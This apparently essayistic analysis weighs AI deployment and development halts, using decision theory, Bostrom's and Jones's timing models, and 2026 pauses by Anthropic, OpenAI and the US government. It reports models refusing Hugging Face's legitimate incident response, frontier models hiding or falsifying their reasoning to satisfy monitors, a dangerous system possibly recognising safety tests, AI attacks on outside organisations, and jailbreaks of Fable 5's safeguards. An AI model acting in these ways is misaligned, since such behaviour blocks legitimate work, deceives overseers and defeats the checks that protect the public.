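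Suppose releasing a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Now suppose that research will reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay reduces the benefit of a safe release to 90. The developers will release the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. Waiting is therefore better because of its option value, even though releasing now has a positive expected value. But if the research also carries a 4% chance of a leak as disastrous as an unsafe release, the value of waiting drops to about 42, slightly less than the value of releasing now. The example assumes that research will settle whether the system is safe, which is optimistic.

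Economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin give another reason for caution that doesn't depend on maximin. As *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) recounts, they compare an option whose consequences are well understood with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will make the second option look safer than it is. Releasing an AGI-level system has more unknown consequences than keeping today's AI. It's less clear that most of the surprises would be unpleasant, since they could include new cures.

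### The worst outcome of each option

Contained research may look like the cautious choice, because it keeps the system away from the public. Whether maximin favours it depends on what can go wrong inside the facility and outside it:

| Option | Worst outcome if containment and bans never fail | Worst outcome if a leak can cause extinction | Worst outcome if a ban on development can also fail |
|---|---|---|---|
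| Deploy now | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Contained research | AGI's benefits never arrive | Extinction | Extinction |
| Full stop | AGI's benefits never arrive | AGI's benefits never arrive | Extinction |
| What maximin favours | Contained research or a full stop | A full stop | Nothing: all three tie |

If containment is perfect, the worst outcome of contained research is that nobody ever establishes that the system is safe, and the halt becomes permanent. A full stop has the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks the two equally. It would be sensible to break the tie in favour of contained research, because it might lead to a safe release. Sunstein similarly recommends comparing the best outcomes when the worst are about equally bad.

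If a leak can cause extinction, maximin no longer favours contained research over immediate deployment. Both have the same worst outcome, and maximin ignores probability, even though extinction may be a hundred times as likely under one as under the other. Only halting development avoids that outcome. Someone who supports a deployment halt because of maximin should therefore support a development halt instead, unless a catastrophic leak is too unlikely to count as realistic. Deciding whether it is requires estimating its probability, and people turned to maximin because they didn't trust such estimates.

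A full stop could also end in extinction. Somebody might build the system in secret, or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had an AGI-level system to help stop it. Extinction is then the worst outcome of each of the three options, so maximin doesn't favor any of them. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a stricter principle that removes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If extinction falls below that level, the principle removes all three. Even the permanent loss of AGI's benefits might count as an existential catastrophe, since the term isn't limited to extinction.

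The better argument for contained research uses probabilities, however rough. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if developers deploy now, 1% with contained research and 0.5% with a full stop. Moving from deployment to containment removes nine percentage points of risk. Moving from containment to a full stop removes only another half a point and gives up the research. Many people would think the first step worthwhile but hesitate over the second. Those who hesitate accept that the value of the research might outweigh half a percentage point of extinction risk. A supporter of contained research therefore can't also hold that no benefit outweighs such a risk, unless the research lowers the risk by more than it adds.

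### When the precaution is dangerous

Manson objects to principles that treat the mere possibility of catastrophe as a sufficient reason to act. Turner and Hartzell compare this objection to a reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. Critics answered that God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. In the same way, a precaution against one catastrophe might cause another. A halt on AGI could let a less careful state reach AGI first, or lead to a war over enforcement.

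Sunstein (2003) generalizes the objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a strong enough precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's answer is that no version of the precautionary principle may recommend a precaution that the same version would also forbid. If the possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out both the release and the halt, one has to demand stronger evidence of danger until the principle can consistently recommend something. For example, one might count only dangers that have already appeared in a milder form. AI models have already attacked outside organisations without permission, but no country has gone to war over an AI ban, so under that standard the principle might block a release and allow a halt.

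Steel's method avoids paralysis, but its result depends heavily on the choice of standard. An opponent of the halt could propose a standard that counts the long record of countries cheating on arms treaties, and the halt might then fail it too. Another difficulty, raised by Turner and Hartzell, is that a principle meant for uncertain threats stops applying to them if it demands too much evidence.

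Steel also examined past cases in which critics accused regulators of being too cautious. Often the regulators had done nothing, and where they had acted, the measures were mostly minor and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Slow responses to real dangers had done far more damage. This is a good reason to suspect that governments usually act too late, but it provides only limited support for a worldwide halt on AGI, which would be a much bigger intervention than a warning label.

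Peterson made a more formal objection, arguing that any serious precautionary decision rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders replied that his proof assumed people could list all the outcomes and compare their likelihoods, which they can't do in the cases where they want to be cautious. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) has since made that reply much weaker by extending the results to cases where people have no reliable probabilities and cannot compare the values involved.

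Looking for a single rule may be a mistake. *There is no core to precaution* argues, with examples from navigation, that precaution is a collection of separate practices suited to different stages of dealing with a problem. An AI halt would need several of these practices. Stopping a release, testing a system in isolation and releasing it to a few users first are all cautious, but a regulator would do them at different times and for different reasons.

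### Small risks that add up

A precautionary principle that covered every conceivable catastrophe would have governments acting on implausible threats. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, avoids this with a two-step test. A threat must first reach a minimum level of plausibility. After that, the worse the harm would be, the less additional evidence people need before they act. Fears that 5G phone networks would ruin people's health fail the first step, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant. Extinction from AI probably passes, given how many specialists take it seriously, but some specific scenarios may not.

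Another way to keep tiny probabilities from dominating the decision is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society of a hundred billion free and happy people, and suggests that no future could be so good that it would be worth giving up this society for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If value has such a limit, adding trillions more people eventually makes little difference, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction no longer overrides everything else, though a 5% chance would still matter a great deal.

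Ignoring small risks creates a problem of its own when they come in a series. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies to AI an argument by another philosopher, Johanna Thoma. Each new system may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, so no single release looks risky enough to trigger a precautionary principle, although the whole series does. Suppose a company makes a hundred releases, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction:

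chance of surviving them all = 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.905

total risk ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or about 9.5%

A regulator who blocked only releases with a risk above 1% would approve every release in the series. Adding up the risk across releases would help only partly. The total passes 1% at the eleventh release, but that release is no more dangerous than the tenth, and the company could fairly ask why it should be the one to stop. In practice, nobody would know the risks precisely enough to say which release took the total past 1%.

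Vredenburgh concludes that the precautionary principle doesn't determine whether to judge AI releases individually or together. Each release on its own brings large benefits for very little risk, and precaution may even favour it. But if the releases are judged together, a ban may be warranted. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about which view politicians will take, given how they have handled climate change.

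The 9.5% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all hundred systems shared a single possible flaw, which would prove fatal at the first release or not at all, the total risk would be only 0.1%. If later systems were more capable and therefore more dangerous, the total would be higher than 9.5%. To avoid approving the whole series by accident, a regulator could set a limit on its total risk in advance. Keeping the total below 1% over a hundred releases would require a risk of at most about 0.01% for each. Nobody can measure a risk of extinction that precisely, but under a limit the company would at least have to explain why it thought the hundredth release was acceptable, not just the first.

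Some dangers build up without any single system being dangerous. Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as a sudden attack, and accumulative ones, in which AI spreads through banks, governments and armies and gradually makes them more fragile. Banks can similarly run down their cash reserves for years without trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another, until a shock arrives that they could once have absorbed. A system in a sealed facility isn't connected to banks or armies, so a deployment halt avoids most of the accumulative risk from new systems, even if it does nothing about a sudden escape.

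Repeated risks also accumulate inside the containment facility. A hundred experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of a leak that causes extinction, carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. A safety board that approved them one by one, because each added so little risk, would accept that total without ever having agreed to it. The board should set a limit on the total risk of the research programme before the first experiment, and stop the programme when it reaches that limit.

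## How long a halt is worth when waiting also costs lives

A longer halt gives researchers more time to make an AGI-level system safe, but people keep dying of things the system might have cured. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a released system could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a two-year halt would lead to more than 12 million additional deaths. But two years could still be far too short if the system might kill everyone.

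In his paper on timing, Bostrom looks for the length of delay that would be best for people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes on living, whereas everyone now alive will die of something.

### Now or never

His simplest case allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and if medicine could keep everyone's risk that low, life expectancy would be about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Suppose a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if:

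(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 0.029

x < 0.97

So a launch raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%.

The limit depends heavily on the size of the medical benefit. The 1,400-year figure requires a cure for ageing, which an AGI-level system might not find for a long time if it is only about as clever as good human scientists. It also requires everyone to get the cure. One commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. If only one person in a hundred got the cure, the limit would be about 25%.

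### Choosing a date

A real decision-maker can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, people face a constant yearly risk of death of 2.5% until the launch and 0.07% after it. Meanwhile, research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed percentage each year. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is:

best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

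Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose research lowers the risk by 10% a year. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and zero if it starts at 5%. The best wait is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is only 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes just 1% a year, it is better to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

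Bostrom then changes what counts as a good outcome. The table shows the best wait when research lowers the risk by 10% a year, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

| Assumption | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A year of life counts 3% less for each year further in the future | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
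| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a life that is already long | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and count for little. These changes move the launch date by a few years but leave the general pattern intact. The launch is still very dangerous, though. Under the last row's assumptions, a risk that started at 50% is still about 21% at the best time to launch.

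### A pause once the system exists

The model closest to a deployment halt separates the years before anyone has AGI from a pause between having it and deploying it. Bostrom assumes moderate safety progress before AGI, a burst once researchers have the real system, and a slowdown as they run out of easier problems. One of his eight scenarios divides the pause like this:

| Period after AGI exists | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the original risk left at the end |
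|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next five years | 5% | 40% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

If the risk is 5% when AGI arrives, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if the risk is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when a new period begins, because waiting suddenly becomes less productive then. With a starting risk of 50%, the launch would still carry a risk of about 26%, so a regulator who demanded strong evidence of safety would probably not approve it.

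In many of Bostrom's scenarios, people should reach AGI sooner if they can, because a year spent studying the real system reduces the risk more than a year spent preparing for it. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument for halting deployment and against halting development, but it relies on the burst of progress, whose size he assumed rather than measured. Without that burst, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI.

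The best length for a pause also depends on people's risk of dying during it. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause shrinks from 6.3 years to 2.6 if the yearly risk of death doubles when AGI arrives. If the risk of death immediately falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause grows to 18 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden fall is unlikely because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Still, a sealed facility that sent out useful medical results could make a longer halt easier to justify.

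In the last version, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and launch early if the system keeps passing. In the same scenario, they wait an average of 8.9 years if the initial risk was 99% and 1.4 years if it was 1%, because even then they need time to find out that the risk is low.

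Averaged over all seven possibilities, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where research stays productive for longer, testing slightly raises the risk at launch but shortens people's wait for the benefits from 6.3 years to 4.2. If a dangerous system recognised the tests, though, researchers would launch early when they should have waited.

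### When the facility can leak

Bostrom's models have no separate term for a catastrophic leak during the pause. The following simpler example adds one. Its numbers are invented except for the 2.5% yearly risk of death, which is Bostrom's.

Let the risk at launch fall smoothly from p₀, so that after t years it is p(t) = p₀e<sup>−λt</sup>. Let m be the yearly chance that a person dies before the launch. If we ignore the value of the years spent waiting, the aim is simply to maximise the chance of being alive after the launch:

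chance = e<sup>−mt</sup> × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but gives people more time to die first. The two effects balance when:

p ÷ (1 − p) = m ÷ λ

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, λ is 0.2 (a fall of about 18% a year), and m is 2.5%. Then m ÷ λ is 0.125, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 11%. That takes ln(0.5 ÷ 0.111) ÷ 0.2, or about 7.5 years. Bostrom's formula, which does count the years before the launch, gives 7.7 years.

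If there is also a 5% chance each year that a leak kills everyone, the total yearly hazard is 7.5%, and the best wait falls to about three years.

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would leave ordinary deaths out of m. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, the best wait without leaks is about 23 years, much longer than for people who want to survive personally. With a 5% yearly risk of a fatal leak, the best wait falls to 4.5 years.

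| Yearly chance of a fatal leak | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait if only extinction counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 6.1 years | 11 years |
| 5% | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

Leaky containment shortens the best halt on either ethical view. It also narrows the difference between the halts the two views favor, because which other deaths one counts matters less when leaks are the main danger. Supporters of a long halt for the sake of future generations therefore have the most to gain from better containment. With a 5% yearly risk of a fatal leak, a 23-year halt would give humanity about a 31% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

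The example assumes that a leak stays equally deadly throughout the halt, but research that made the system safer might also make a leak less likely to kill anyone. Suppose leaks happen at a rate of 10% a year, and a leak is as likely to be fatal as a launch would be at that time, a risk that starts at 50% and falls as research continues. The best halt is then about 5 years for people now alive and 20 years if only extinction counts. But if developers kept making the system more capable, leaks could become more dangerous, and the best halt might be even shorter than in the table.

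A development halt avoids the risk of a leak but may slow safety research. Suppose λ is only 0.05 under a development halt and stays at 0.2 under contained research, which carries a constant 5% yearly risk of a fatal leak. Contained research is then slightly better for people now alive, giving them a 58% chance of surviving until after a safe launch, compared with 54% under a development halt. If only extinction counts, the development halt is much better. It would last about 65 years and give humanity a 92% chance of survival, compared with 63% under contained research. People who agree on the facts about the technology could therefore support different halts.

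Bostrom's 2.5% annual risk of death also overstates how many people would die during a halt. It gives the right life expectancy, but about 62 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8%. The figures differ because his models spread the risk of death evenly over people's lives, while most real deaths come in old age. Using 0.8% in the example raises the best wait without leaks from 7.5 years to about 13. That is slightly too long, because the people now alive will face higher risks as they age.

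### Whose lives count

No single date is best for everyone. In the example without leaks, an immediate launch is best for anyone whose own yearly risk of death is above 20%. A healthy 20-year-old would do best to wait more than 20 years, nearly as long as someone who cares only about preventing extinction. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the halt.

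Bostrom rejects the view that extra years matter more to the young because people who have reached 70 have already had a full life. He accepts that this view would make the best halt significantly longer, but he thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

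The most serious criticism of Bostrom's calculations is that they count only people now alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the distant future matters enormously. Häggström also objects that the paper replaces people's actual wishes with their life expectancy. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

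Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the discussion under Bostrom's paper, arguing that a count of healthy years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he does not consider concern for existing people the whole of morality, and was working out what that one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He also noted that although love for one's children favours a later launch, love for one's elderly parents favours an earlier one. He added that people can analyse the consequences of a choice regardless of who should make it.

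Another commenter, habryka, thought the choice of ethics had determined the result. If only the present generation matters, and only AI can let it live for centuries, almost any gamble on AI looks worthwhile. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything on a slim hope of immortality, and we might never have been born. Bostrom replied that governments do spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. That's true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. As habryka pointed out, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

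Even modest concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter reran the simple timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Using the same formula, I calculate that the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. In the rerun, immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's original table.

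Another objection is to a footnote in which Bostrom allows "risk" to mean the share of humanity that dies. Then a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and the second is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what happens to average life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. But none of those models includes any value for people who would be born later.

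*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends the focus on people now alive. It disputes the claim that extinction carries a moral weight that ordinary risks do not, and traces that claim to Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. One can accept part of this argument, since a policy that let millions die for a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be hard to defend to their families. But it doesn't follow that future people should count for nothing, and the rerun of Bostrom's model suggests that giving them even a little weight would justify a halt of several years.

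### Growth instead of longer lives

The first model in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) considers AI's effect on income and leaves out medicine. In this model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. An average American year of life is worth about $250,000, around six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, and they should switch AI off when the ratio reaches ten (10% growth divided by 1% risk).

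How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as Jones assumes in his more cautious cases, they should stop within 4.5 years, after a total risk of about 4% at most. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% rather than 1%, they should never switch AI on.

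His second model treats extinction as a single risk at the start, as Bostrom does, and lets AI extend life as well. The table gives the highest acceptable risk when AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| How quickly extra income loses its value | AI does not extend life | AI doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

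In the two cautious cases, people would accept very little risk for wealth alone, even if AI made them infinitely rich. They would accept much more risk for longer lives, because a gain in survival directly offsets a risk of death. So the case against a long halt, as both economists and philosophers make it, depends mainly on whether AI will defeat disease and ageing, and much less on economic growth.

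Jones's limits are far below Bostrom's 97%, mostly because he assumes a smaller medical gain. Under Bostrom's simple rule, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year, which lowers that limit to about 25%. Faster growth then raises it slightly.

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk for someone who cares about the distant future falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can exceed 90% if AI also lengthens life, because every later generation would live longer too. But he compares using AI with never using it. If people can wait until AI is safer, future generations can get nearly all the benefits at much lower risk. Jones recognises that delay may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk.

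He also warns that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, he says the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might too, because extra income is worth more to them. Both are reasons to want an early launch, but a government should probably give much more weight to poor people's gains from extra income than to entrepreneurs' tolerance for risk.

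Spending more on safety could reduce the conflict between the interests of present and future people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Suppose such spending doubled the pace of safety research in the leak-free example above, from 0.2 to 0.4. The best wait for people now alive would fall from 7.5 years to 5.4, and their chance of surviving until after a safe launch would rise from 74% to 82%.

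### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom does not treat his results as a case for any particular policy, because a real pause would be much messier than choosing a date. If it came too early, it might achieve little and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork while the dangers remained. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public would see less of it. Enforcing a pause might require powers that a government would be reluctant to give up.

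A deployment halt avoids the first problem better than most pauses because it begins only when there is an AGI-level system to study, but it still faces the others. One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that many of his examples are failed pauses and don't count against a successful one. But governments can only attempt a halt and can't guarantee its success, so the calculation should include the chance that it goes badly.

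The failure most relevant to Bostrom's models is a short pause that never ends. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if everyone is rational, because the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait. By the time they grow old, others like them will have taken their place. A regulator could make this less likely by setting an acceptable level of risk in advance, instead of choosing a new waiting period each year, and by giving seriously ill people a say in setting that level.

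## Whether a halt would hold among competing companies and states

The fifth premise of the case for a halt is that governments and developers can sustain it until the exit condition holds. Nobody has tried a full deployment halt, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each temporarily held back a model, and the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. These stops all ended within weeks or a few months.

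### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations responsible for important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic would consider a wider release of models this capable once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it would decide for itself when those safeguards were good enough.

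Only the model's general release stopped; Anthropic's staff and partners kept using it, and the company went on developing its successor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted partner organisations, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged officials' trust.

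The restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected users. If a customer asks Fable 5 about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, separate AI systems pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. The halt ended because Anthropic judged that its safeguards against misuse were robust enough, a much easier condition to meet than showing that the model itself is safe.

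For its defensive programme, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The sales it gave up by delaying the model's release are harder to estimate. The delay had a clear benefit. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

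The government then imposed a halt of its own. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The department then required a licence for any foreign national to use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. The company said the jailbreak was narrow, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop almost all new releases.

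About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that officials had relaxed the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said no developer could provide those, so the two sides presumably agreed on weaker ones.

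The government showed that it could stop a deployment within hours. At the administration's request, a competitor, OpenAI, also initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, Fortune (2026) reported. But the dispute lasted only 18 days and ended in a negotiated settlement, which makes it a poor precedent for keeping a system contained until it is safe.

### OpenAI's pause and the delay to Astra

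OpenAI's pause was almost the reverse of a deployment halt, because the company stopped some research but kept selling its products. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

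On August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, it also paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued, and describes the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

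OpenAI resumed its largest run on August 28, but four days later it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In an essay published on November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that pause included the largest run, the run stopped again less than five weeks after resuming.

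An OpenAI spokesperson said in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". By September 1, the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In one set of tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The US government was among the first testers to get access to its full hacking abilities.

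OpenAI decided all of this under its own safety framework, which it was rewriting at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The company may have had good reasons to rewrite a document that mostly dated from 2023. But a developer that can change the conditions for ending a halt while it is under way can also end it whenever the burden becomes too great.

OpenAI has not given a total cost. Experts told *Fortune* that investigating the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. Idle chips could cost much more. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, leaving an assumed 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would have cost about $67 million. The real loss was probably smaller because other work continued.

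Astra's safeguards also hurt customers by blocking some legitimate security work. Hugging Face had already had this problem with models from another company, Anthropic. They refused to help it respond to the July attack, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills reported that by November, employees at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some insiders expect researchers to solve the control problem, but others aren't convinced. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

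Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees nevertheless told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

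Anthropic is right that internal use leaves much of the danger in place, even though it keeps a model away from criminals. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff "heavily" used the unreleased Model 2 for coding, generating data and other tasks. The company describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so it hadn't given up a planned product.

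A rule that allowed only internal use might well last longer than a strict halt, because it would give the developer most of what it wants. The developer could keep using its best system to write software and build the next system. For the same reason, compliance with the rule would be little evidence that companies would accept containment.

### How much time a rival allows

If one company holds a system back, the public is protected from that kind of system only until another company releases something similar. Roughly:

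time gained = the shorter of the planned halt and the time until a rival's release

In the earlier example, two years of contained research cut the risk of releasing a system from 10% to 4%. If the risk falls at a steady percentage rate and a rival catches up after six months, the first company will have cut its risk only to about 8% by then. The rival's system might still carry the full 10% if the rival had done none of that research. Sharing safety methods would help, though some of them could also help the rival build a stronger system.

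A halt is harder to keep when there are more developers. Suppose five companies could each release an AGI-level system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back for two years. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. In practice their decisions are linked, since one company's release gives the others a strong reason to follow.

On the day in 2026 that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI also planned to give its model only to selected companies, so the model did not immediately make Anthropic's caution pointless. In August, however, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, days before OpenAI published an account of its own pause. While OpenAI was restricting Astra, Anthropic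 released models that would block or redirect 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some of the earlier blocks and redirections had probably been needless, but the timing shows how a cautious company can lose customers to a competitor.

Unlike a development halt, a deployment halt lets a company that holds back continue its research, so it need not fall behind technically. It still loses revenue, and a rival that keeps selling can spend its revenue on more chips. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, which made any delay more expensive.

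Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, also limit the time a halt gains. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. If the lag is six months and their developers don't join the halt, anyone may be able to download a comparable system six months after a closed company finishes one. A two-year halt therefore needs either the open-weight developers to take part or some way to stop them from getting enough chips.

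OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics suspect their motives because both companies would gain from restrictions on such models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A rule that serves the leading companies' interests may still be necessary for a halt, but an independent body would be better placed to argue for it.

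### Pausing together

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. Its revised policy argues that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This is a fair objection to pausing alone. It is also a reason to arrange for everyone to pause at once, and Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, had set out a scheme for doing so:

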